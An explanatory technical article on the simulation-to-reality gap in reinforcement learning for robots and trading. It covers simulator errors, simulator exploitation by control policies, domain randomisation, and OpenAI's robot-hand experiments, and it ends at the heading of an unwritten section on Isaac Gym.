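# The simulation-to-reality gap in reinforcement learning for robotics and finance, and whether massively parallel GPU simulation narrows it

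## What the simulation-to-reality gap is and where it comes from

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulated system and the real one, together with the loss of performance that often follows when a control program moves from the first to the second. Engineers encounter it mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. These programs are usually trained in a simulator before they are used on a real robot or in a real market, because a robot learning to walk by trial and error would fall thousands of times and a trading program would lose real money.

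Since 2021, simulators on graphics processors (GPUs) have run thousands of copies of a task at once, cutting some training runs from days to minutes. Whether this also narrows the gap between a program's behaviour in simulation and in reality depends on what caused the gap.

### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

A reinforcement learning problem has a few standard parts. The state is the full condition of the system at one moment: for a walking robot, the position and speed of the body and of every joint, and the ground underneath. The observation is what the program receives of that state through its sensors. The program then chooses an action, such as a target angle for each joint, and the system moves to a new state. A number called the reward scores the step. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so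 as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less:

$$J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy runs in the system $\mathcal M$, which is a Markov decision process, or a partially observable one when the sensors don't measure the whole state.

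A simulator is an approximate copy of $\mathcal M$ that replaces the transition rule $T$, which gives the next state after an action, and the observation rule $O$, which gives the sensor readings for a state. Training needs many steps of both. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation on hardware.

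Parallel environments are copies of the simulated task that run at the same time and supply data to one learner. Throughput is the number of simulated steps they produce per second of computing time. Both ideas predate the GPU simulators. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with 25 simulated runs in parallel. Each gait took 7 million steps and between 3 and 4.5 hours to train. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, simulated ANYmal, a dog-sized robot, at nearly 500,000 steps per second on a single desktop computer, and their longest training sessions still took about 11 hours.

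How much a learning method gains from simulation throughput depends on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy method updates the policy using only steps that the current policy has just produced, then discards them, while an off-policy method stores old steps and reuses them. On-policy methods therefore need more simulated data, but they suit parallel simulation because each update can draw on a large fresh batch. Tan and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method, partly because it is easy to run in parallel.

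### Two gaps, two formulas

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate the error in the simulator from the error in the score. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real system. Its two main components concern dynamics and perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

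$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The dynamics gap is the average of $D$ between the simulator's and the real system's distributions over the next state, taken across states and actions that occurred on the real system. Engineers usually estimate it more crudely, by replaying the actions from a recorded real run in the simulator and averaging the squared distance between the two paths.

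The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's return in simulation and its return in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

A small reality gap does not guarantee a small performance gap. The formula for dynamics averages over states that the real system visited, but a policy in training goes to other states. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a published neural network simulator, trained to predict the next state of the ANYmal D robot, and trained 18 copies of it further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed in a separate physics model. Singh used that physics model in place of a real robot.

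A policy can transfer well from a simulator that is wrong in many respects if the policy tolerates the errors. Aljalbout and colleagues consider a perfect simulator neither achievable nor necessary.

Because the performance gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a policy did better in simulation or in reality. For the Minitaur robot, the galloping policy of Tan and colleagues reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot, while their trotting policy was faster on the robot, at 0.60 against 0.50. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software agents built on large AI models, defines the gap as the simulated score minus the real one, so a positive gap means that the simulator overstated the policy's performance.

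Either version can be small for a bad policy. A policy that makes the robot fall over immediately in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues express the goal of transfer as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap, and taken literally, the falling robot's policy would satisfy that formula. The gap is informative only alongside the real score. Anyone comparing several policies also needs to know how closely simulated scores track real ones.

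### Where robot simulators depart from robots

Contact is among the hardest parts of the physics to compute quickly. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a fingertip can switch between sticking and slipping, so fast simulators use simplified shapes and force laws. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one resulting failure to a single constant. In a simulated task, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one four-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. PhysX, a physics engine that also underlies the GPU training framework Isaac Lab, had computed an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall, although the two did not touch. It had then removed the whole overlap in one step. The benchmark recorded this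 as a failure of the policy, which understated the policy's performance. With a smaller threshold in the collision code, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, against 89 before.

Wrong parameters can make a policy fail on the real robot even when the simulator's equations are right. Bolt is a small two-legged robot with point feet and no arms, so it has little margin for error. Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* that without an accurate model of joint friction, the robot collapses as soon as the policy takes over. Some parameters are also hard to measure. Hwangbo and colleagues took ANYmal's masses and inertias from its design files and expected errors of up to about 20%, because the files left out cabling and electronics.

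Numerical integration introduces errors that exist only in the computer. A simulator advances time in small steps, and the simplest scheme, Euler's method, treats speed and force as constant during each step. A frictionless spring should keep the same total energy, but Euler's method multiplies that energy by $1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$ at each step, where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a spring that swings once a second gains 0.4% per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains 39%. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, describes swimmers that the computer artist Karl Sims bred in the 1990s in a simulation that used this method. Some of them twitched small body parts very fast, which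 gained them energy from the integration error and let them swim at unrealistic speeds.

Sensor noise widens the perception gap. In simulation, a policy often receives exact joint angles and speeds. On a robot, these are estimates that drift, lag and occasionally drop out, as Bao and colleagues describe. Simulators often imitate this with simple random noise of constant size, but real noise depends on motion, temperature and surfaces. Tan and colleagues compared two sets of observations for the trotting Minitaur robot. The smaller set had four numbers: the body's tilt along two axes and how fast each tilt was changing. The larger set added the eight motor angles. Policies using the larger set scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues believe that more readings leave more room for real observations to differ from those seen in training.

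Actuator lag is the delay and distortion between a command to a joint and the force that the joint delivers. ANYmal's motors drive its legs through springs, which makes the response hard to model. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with idealised motors that produce any torque instantly, and another with a detailed hand-built motor model tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take one step on the real robot without falling, and the legs shook violently. They solved this by training a small neural network on less than four minutes of data from the real motors to predict torque from recent joint errors and speeds. The network's average error on held-out data was 0.74 newton metres, against 3.55 for the idealised motor, and the policy trained with it walked on the real robot.

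Communication delay also contributes to the gap. In the simulator that Tan and colleagues started from, commands took effect and sensor readings arrived instantly. On the real Minitaur, the loop through the computer running the neural network took 15 to 19 milliseconds. A controller that reacts to old information corrects too late, overcorrects and begins to oscillate. The team's first policy, trained without this delay or a realistic motor model, made the real robot fall immediately, and later tests showed that leaving out either one was enough to make a policy fail. Newer robots still have this delay. *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for humanoid robots, reports a measured round trip of 9 to 12 milliseconds from command to first joint movement.

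### Simulator exploitation

Training rewards whatever raises the simulated score, so a policy can earn reward through a simulator error. This is called simulator exploitation. Sims's swimmers are an early example. His jumping creatures also did this by knocking two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

Modern policies can also exploit the simulator. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with and without limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and posture. Their full method exceeded its most frequently broken limit in 0.5% of control steps, compared with 53.4% for the version without limits. They conclude that the version without limits had learned to exploit the simulator. Simulated motors survive this, but such a policy is not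 fit to run on real ones. In a milder case from the same experiments, a policy with limits but no penalty on energy use tracked speed commands better and climbed harder terrain in simulation than the full method, but transferred less robustly to the robot.

Exploitation has a statistical side too, and it would exist even if the simulator's errors averaged out to nothing. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, trained on $n$ simulators whose physical properties $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ come at random from some distribution. They show that

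$$\mathbb E\left[\max_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)\right]\;\ge\;\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The left side is the average score that training reports. The right side is the best score that any policy could achieve across the whole distribution. The reported score is therefore optimistic on average. For the same reason, if ten equally good contest entries receive scores with random errors, the winner's score will probably overstate its quality. Muratore and colleagues also prove that adding simulators never increases this bias.

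That result favours parallel simulation, since thousands of environments can each have their own physical properties. But the result assumes that the real system belongs to the same distribution as the simulators. If a thousand copies of a simulator share one faulty collision routine, a policy can exploit the fault in every copy.

### Where simulated markets depart from markets

Trading fits the same scheme. *FinRL-Meta* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) provides environments for training trading programs. In these environments, the state includes the trader's cash, holdings and recent prices. The action is an order to buy, sell or hold, and a common reward is the change in the portfolio's value. The simulator is usually a backtest, which tests a trading strategy on recorded past prices.

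Four things can make backtest results differ from live trading results. Prices are noisy and their patterns change over time, so a policy can learn movements that never recur. Historical data often omit companies that have since been delisted, which makes past investments look safer than they were (survivorship bias). A researcher who retunes a strategy until its backtest looks good has partly selected for luck (backtest overfitting). Recorded prices also do not respond to the simulated trader's orders, so the backtest leaves out market impact.

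Market impact is easiest to see in a limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest sell orders and pays more for the rest. A simple backtest fills the whole purchase at the recorded price and charges the same percentage fee regardless of order size, such as the 0.1% of each trade that Liu and colleagues mention.

Liu and colleagues also borrow the parallel technique of Isaac Gym, an early GPU simulator for robots, to run hundreds of market environments at once. The analogy with robotics is weak because a backtest replays a single past, and running more copies of it adds no new history. A physics engine can keep generating new situations because its equations apply to positions that nobody has recorded.

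### Changing the simulator, or hardening the policy

Engineers can respond to a reality gap by making the simulator more accurate or by training a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors. In most successful work they do both.

System identification belongs to the first kind. The engineer records the real robot's response to known commands, and then searches for the simulator settings that reproduce it. Bao and colleagues write the search as

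$$\theta^*,\Delta^*=\arg\min_{\theta,\Delta}\;\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\ell\big(y^{\text{real}}_{t,k},\,\hat y^{\text{sim}}_{t,k}(\theta,\Delta)\big)+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2_W$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of physical parameters, such as masses and friction, $\Delta$ is the system's delay, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between real and simulated outputs at time $t$ of recording $k$. The last term keeps $\theta$ close to the initial estimate $\theta_0$. When the equations lack something and no parameter values can fit the data, engineers add a learned correction, which is a model fitted to real data that adjusts the simulator's actions, forces or predicted states. The motor network for ANYmal is an example.

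Domain randomisation belongs to the second kind. Each training episode uses a simulator with randomly drawn properties, in the hope that the real system will look like one more variation. Tan and colleagues varied the Minitaur's mass from 80% to 120% of its measured value and the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, among other things. Engineers call it zero-shot transfer when the resulting policy works on the real system with no further training.

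In simulated tests across many conditions, policies that Tan and colleagues trained with randomisation varied less but scored lower on average than those trained without it, which also reached a higher peak. Bao and colleagues add that randomisation requires much more training data and that its ranges are hard to choose. Narrow ranges may miss the real robot, and wide ones can make the task unlearnable or the policy overcautious. One way to address the difficulty of choosing ranges is automatic domain randomisation, which widens them as the policy improves.

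Randomization also cannot make up for every flaw in a simulator. Tan and colleagues trained three groups of 100 trotting policies, picked the three from each group that did best in simulation, and ran each one three times on the robot. The first group trained in a basic simulator. The second trained in the same simulator with random pushes, which they found had much the same effect as randomizing physical properties. Both groups did well in simulation and badly on the robot. Only the third group, trained with random pushes in a simulator that included realistic motors and delay, performed about equally well in both.

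In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained with randomisation in Isaac Gym tracked a recorded human motion successfully in every trial in the Genesis simulator, but in only 10% of trials in MuJoCo, a third simulator. Training in three simulators together, none of them MuJoCo, raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 100%. Randomising masses and friction coefficients changes the numbers in the equations, whereas switching simulators changes the equations and how the computer solves them. All of these tests took place in simulation, so they measure robustness to modelling choices and provide only indirect evidence about performance on hardware.

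### The cost of a wrong simulator and the cost of incomplete training

To judge what faster simulation contributes, it helps to divide a policy's shortfall in the real world into two parts. The division is bookkeeping for the cases in the following sections and not an established result. Let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the policy that would do best on the real system, $\pi_{\text{full}}$ the policy that complete training in the simulator would produce, and $\pi$ the policy that training did produce. Then

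$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{best}})-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\underbrace{J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{best}})-J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{full}})}_{\text{cost of a wrong simulator}}+\underbrace{J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{full}})-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)}_{\text{cost of incomplete training}}$$

Nobody can measure these terms exactly, since the best possible policy for a real robot is unknown, but they show where faster simulation helps. Parallel environments reduce the performance lost to incomplete training, because they supply more steps in the same time. The performance lost to an inaccurate simulator does not depend on computing time. If the simulator leaves out the delay in the motors, even a fully trained policy will be optimized for motors without delay.

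Faster simulation can still narrow the gap indirectly, in two ways. It can make wider randomisation practical, which changes the simulator that the policy trains in, and it can allow more rounds of testing and correction. The general recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues ends with a loop of training in simulation, testing on the real system, adjusting the simulator and retraining. If each training session takes eleven hours, a team completes perhaps one round a day. If training takes minutes, the time needed for tests on the robot limits the number of rounds.

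Pursuing higher throughput can also widen the gap. Accurate solvers and short time steps need more computation, so a designer can simulate faster by using cruder physics, but simulator errors then hurt real-world performance more.

An example with invented success rates shows how these quantities change. Suppose the best possible policy for a grasping task would succeed in 95% of real attempts. A team trains four policies, one for each combination of simulator (single or randomised) and computing budget (small or large enough to complete the training).

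| Invented example | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Performance gap | Cost of a wrong simulator | Cost of incomplete training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator, small budget | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 25 points | 20 points |
| Single simulator, large budget | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 25 points | 0 points |
| Randomised simulator, small budget | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 10 points | 47 points |
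| Randomised simulator, large budget | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 10 points | 0 points |

With the single simulator, the larger budget raises real success from 50% to 70%, but the performance gap nearly triples. With the small budget, randomisation lowers real success from 50% to 38%, the worst result in the table, even though its gap is the smallest, at 2 points. With the large budget, randomisation raises real success by 15 points. In this example, faster simulation narrowed the gap only because the team used the extra speed for randomisation.

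Stopping training early can also improve real performance. Suppose that the policy with 70% real success trains for longer and begins to exploit a fault in the simulator. Its simulated score rises from 98% to 99%, but its real score falls to 62%. Muratore and colleagues built a stopping rule into their training algorithm to limit this kind of overfitting. With a faster simulator, training reaches the harmful stage sooner. The risk of overfitting is greater in a backtest, where the policy trains repeatedly on the same recorded prices.

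## OpenAI's robot hand and domain randomisation, 2018–2019

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a 2026 survey, traces modern work on turning objects in a robot hand to two experiments at OpenAI. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block, and in 2019 they trained the same type of hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. They used thousands of processor cores, before GPU physics simulators became available to most robotics groups. They also measured on the real hand what each part of domain randomisation contributed.

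### Random images, then random physics

Researchers first used domain randomisation on images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network was accurate to 1.5 centimetres on real camera images, even with other objects in view and the target partly hidden.

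Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied domain randomisation to physics. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a target on a table. Each simulated episode used new random values for 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the time between actions. The policy did not receive these values, but it was a recurrent neural network, whose memory of earlier steps let it estimate the physics from how the arm and puck had responded. The policy reliably pushed the real puck to its targets with no further training.

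### What OpenAI varied

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used a machine that is much harder to control, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 degrees of freedom and 20 motors that move it by pulling on tendons. The policy had to turn a block on the palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a random target orientation, after which a new target appeared. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets. The score was the number of targets reached in a row.

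The team knew that its simulator, MuJoCo, was a poor match for this hand. The simulated motors turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons, and the simulated fingertips were rigid. To reduce the mismatch, the team first chose sensors that a simulator can imitate. The hand's touch sensors respond to temperature and air pressure as well as force, and its joint sensors are noisy, so the policy used neither. It received the fingertip positions from a motion-capture system, and the block's position and orientation from either the same system or three ordinary cameras.

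The team then calibrated the simulator. It recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand and adjusted 264 simulator values until the simulated joints moved in nearly the same way. Only then did it randomise, mostly around the calibrated values:

| Group | Examples of what varied between or within episodes |
|---|---|
| Physics | Block size by up to 5% either way; masses from 50% to 150%; friction from 70% to 130%; joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value |
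| Unmodelled effects | Slack in the tendons; a delay of about 80 milliseconds on a random half of the motors; motion-capture markers that vanish for a second; small random pushes on the block |
| Observation noise | An error of about 5 millimetres in the block's position, constant for the episode, plus a smaller one at every step |
| Images (camera version) | Colours, shininess, four to six lights, contrast, small shifts of the cameras |

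The group of unmodelled effects differs in kind from the others because it partly corrects the simulator, in the sense used in the previous section. MuJoCo's model of the hand had no tendon slack or delay, so the team wrote simple models of both and then varied them.

### Why the policy needed a memory

Most of the random values stayed the same for a whole episode, so a policy with memory could infer from its first few moves how heavy the block was or how fast a finger could move. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, which reached a median of 13 consecutive successes on the real hand. The median was 3.5 when only the policy lacked memory, and 3 when the value network, which predicts future reward during training, lacked it too. The team tested the three policies at different times, and the hand's condition may have changed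 between tests. Memory also helped in simulation, but only with randomisation. Without randomisation, networks with and without memory reached the same score in the same time.

The team also found that after five seconds of handling the block, the LSTM's internal state was enough to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although the network had not been trained to predict size. In the 2019 experiments, which included 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the Rubik's Cube, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the policy slowed down again and then recovered.

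### Removing the randomisations one group at a time

To find out which randomisations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies, each with a different subset of the listed randomisations, and ran each one ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them equally.

| Training simulator | Mean successes on the hand | Median | Best and worst trial |
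|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 18.8 | 13 | 50 and 1 |
| Without observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 and 1 |
| Without physics randomisation | 3.5 | 2 | 7 and 1 |
| Without unmodelled effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 and 0 |
| No randomisations | 1.1 | 0 | 6 and 0 |

In simulation, the policy with all randomisations had a median of 50, the maximum possible, and a mean of 43.4, so even the best policy in the table lost most of its score on the real hand. The team plotted training curves for the other four policies, each measured in the policy's own training simulator. The policy trained with no randomisations and the one trained without unmodelled effects learned fastest, but their medians on the real hand were 0 and 2 respectively.

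Each row of the table reports ten trials of one trained policy, and scores within a row vary widely, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 is weak evidence of a real effect. The drop to 2 or below is too large to blame on chance. When the policy relied on cameras, whose estimates are less precise than motion capture's, removing observation noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Physics randomisation and the unmodelled effects were both necessary, since removing either one lowered the score about as much as removing both.

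Randomisation slowed training. Without it, learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers. With all the randomisations, the policy needed about 100 years, or 50 hours, to reach the same score.

Some failures came from conditions outside the randomised ranges. With an octagonal prism, the median was 30 rotations in a row in simulation and 5 on the hand. The hand never rotated a sphere more than a few times in a row, and the team suggested this may be because it had not randomised any of the settings for rolling. The team also got a large improvement without changing the physics, by locking the wrist joint that tilts the hand down. The hand had dropped the block most often during that movement, and a policy with the joint locked reached a median of 28.5.

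### Widening the ranges automatically

The team had chosen the 2018 randomisation ranges manually, over months of testing on the robot, and they did not work well for later versions of the hand and simulator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the 2018 policy was run again after OpenAI had modified both, its median number of consecutive successful rotations was still 50 in simulation but fell from 13 to 2 on the hand.

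Their answer was automatic domain randomisation. Each property $\lambda_i$, such as the size of the cube, has a range with a lower end $\phi_i^L$ and an upper end $\phi_i^H$, and the simulator draws its value uniformly between them. The algorithm then adjusts the ends during training:

1. At the start, both ends of every range equal the calibrated value, so there is only one simulator.
2. In about half of the episodes, the algorithm picks one property at random and sets it exactly to one end of its range. It draws all the other properties as usual.
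3. It records how many successes the policy achieves. After 240 such episodes for that end, it takes the average.
4. If the average is at least 20 successes, that end moves outward by a small fixed step. If it is 10 or fewer, the end moves inward.
5. The remaining episodes draw every property from the current ranges. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

One step changes the size of the cube by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the Rubik's Cube varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Real gravity is 9.8, so the policy did not need to cope with 6 or 14, but Akkaya and colleagues wanted enough variety that the network could not memorise a solution for each simulator and would have to learn to adapt.

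They measured the overall breadth of the ranges by their average log-width,

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of randomised properties. On the block task, they took three snapshots of a single training run. As $\mathcal H$ rose from −0.88 to −0.14 and then 0.13, the median on the real hand rose from 0.5 to 2 and then 11.5. A policy from a longer and larger run, with $\mathcal H$ at 0.39, reached 42 out of a possible 50. Breadth and training time rose together in these runs, so the sequence alone cannot separate the two.

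Starting with narrow ranges also sped up learning in simulation. When the team trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at their final widths, training took longer the wider the ranges were.

Randomisation made the vision network less accurate on simulated images but far more accurate on real ones. Without it, the network's error in estimating the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

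### The Rubik's Cube

A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to flip the cube until the right face pointed up and rotate that face by 90 degrees. Akkaya and colleagues tested every policy on one fixed scramble that needed 26 rotations and 17 flips, or 43 successes in a row. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up.

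| Policy | Median successes | Completed half the sequence (22) | Completed all of it (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges from 2018, about two weeks of training | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, about two weeks | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, months | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic randomisation, months, widest ranges | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, reading the faces from cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

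Each row covers ten trials, so 20% is two trials. In the first four rows, cameras located the cube, but sensors inside it measured how far each face had turned. Comparing these rows with the last one shows how much the sensors helped. The full sequence is the hardest case, because no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve and only about three positions need that many. The half sequence is equivalent to solving a cube that is 15 rotations from solved.

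The team also tested the policy with a rubber glove on the hand, with fingers tied together, with a blanket over the hand, and while poking the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and rotations in each condition, but the team did not count them.

### When randomisation works in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked under what conditions a policy trained this way must do well on the real system. They model the randomised simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each choice of the random properties. They measure the gap as

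$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

which is the return of the best possible policy on the real system minus the return of policy $\pi$ there. This is not the performance gap but the total shortfall that the previous section split into two costs. Chen and colleagues assume complete training, so only the cost of not knowing the right simulator remains.

Their argument has three assumptions besides that one:

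- The real system is one of the simulators in the set.
- Training draws the simulators uniformly and finds the policy with the best average return.
- In every simulator, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

The core of the proof is short when there are $M$ simulators. Suppose that some policy $\hat\pi$ exists whose gap is at most $C$ in every one of them. The randomised policy $\pi_{DR}$ has the best average return, so its average gap is no larger than that of $\hat\pi$, and its gaps over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. No gap can be negative, so the gap in the real system cannot exceed the total:

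$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})\le\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Gap}_m(\pi_{DR})\le\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Gap}_m(\hat\pi)\le MC$$

It remains to show that a good $\hat\pi$ exists. When the simulators differ clearly from each other, Chen and colleagues construct one that tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. For simulators that may be nearly identical, they use a learning algorithm that balances exploring with collecting reward, and obtain

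$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The worst possible gap is $H$ itself. The bound grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so in an episode four times as long the total loss about doubles and the loss per step about halves. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the square root of $H$.

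Both constructions need memory. Suppose, for example, that two simulators differ only in which of two pushes turns the block, and that the policy observes only whether its last push worked. A policy with memory tries one push, switches if it fails, and loses at most one step. A policy without memory has no record of which push it just used, so in at least one simulator no more than about half of its pushes will work, and its loss grows in proportion to $H$.

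When properties vary continuously, the set of simulators is infinite and $M$ has no meaning. The bound then uses $1/\nu$ in place of $M$, where $\nu$ is the share of drawn simulators that are close to the real system. If only one simulator in a hundred resembles the real hand, the bound is a hundred times looser than if they all do.

The hand experiments satisfy these assumptions only in part. A hand that has dropped a block cannot pick it up again, so it cannot return to some earlier states, and Chen and colleagues show that without their third assumption the gap can be as large as $H$ allows. The real hand was also outside the set of simulators, because its fingertips were soft and the simulated ones were rigid at every setting of friction and mass. The theory explains why memory and coverage should matter, but it cannot predict the hand's scores.

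### Cautious policies and missing effects

A common objection to wide ranges is that they produce cautious policies. A policy that must hold both slippery and sticky blocks may handle every block as if it were slippery. The Minitaur results in the previous section, where randomised policies varied less but scored lower on average, support this objection, as does the factor $1/\nu$ in the bound above. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) discuss related methods that train for the worst simulators instead of the average one. They consider the resulting caution useful when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and otherwise an unnecessary loss of performance.

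The main reply is that a policy with memory can be careful for a few seconds and then adjust, so it does not have to settle on one compromise. The hand results mostly support this. On the real block task, the policy trained with the widest ranges took 5.2 seconds per success, against 4.5 for the policy with a median of 11.5 successes, but it lasted almost four times as long. However, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the policy was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably before its memory held enough information about the cube.

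The other objection is harder to answer: randomisation can vary only what the simulator contains. On the 2018 hand, an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator lacked. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear among the effects that simulators usually omit, and it changes a robot's stiffness and slack over time. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves and respond by adding disturbances with no physical meaning. In every episode, a neural network with random weights alters the policy's commands:

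$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

The random network also pushes on the cube. Automatic randomisation sets the strength of both disturbances, including $\alpha$. The team hoped that a policy that tolerates many strange disturbances would also tolerate the real ones. Random networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, but the team reports this comparison only for transfer between simulators.

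OpenAI also addressed the gap more directly by correcting the simulator. In the real hand, the last two joints of each finger bend one after the other, but in the 2018 simulator they bent together. For the 2019 work, the team added a simulated tendon and pulleys and recalibrated the joints. On a simplified Rubik's Cube with only two moving parts, a policy trained in the old simulator reached a median of 5 face rotations on the real hand, compared with 15.5 for one trained in the new simulator. Later researchers have also used real data to choose the randomisation ranges. He and Xu describe SimOpt, a 2019 method that adjusts the ranges until simulated runs match recorded real ones.

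### Thousands of processor cores before GPU simulators

In 2018 OpenAI was already simulating hands in parallel on 384 machines with 6,144 processor cores, while eight GPUs updated the network. This produced about 2 years of experience per hour. For the Rubik's Cube, OpenAI used 920 machines with 29,440 cores and 64 GPUs, and accumulated about 13,000 years of experience over several months. GPU simulators later made such training possible without a cluster. Isaac Gym's developers reran a version of the cube task in simulation, and *DeXtreme* (2022) transferred a similar task to a real hand.

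Speed did contribute indirectly, by shortening each round of training and testing. With 768 cores and one GPU, the 2018 training took about 5.5 times as long to reach 20 successes as on the full hardware. At that rate, the 50 hours for full randomisation would have become more than 11 days per round.

But the same amount of computing gave very different results on the real hand depending on what the simulator varied. In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for the block task for just under 14 days each, with the same hardware, network and settings. One used the hand-picked ranges from 2018 and the other used automatic randomisation. Both had a median of 50 successes in simulation, but on the real hand the median was 1 with the hand-picked ranges and 11.5 with automatic randomisation.

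## Isaac Gym and a four-legged robot trained in twenty minutes

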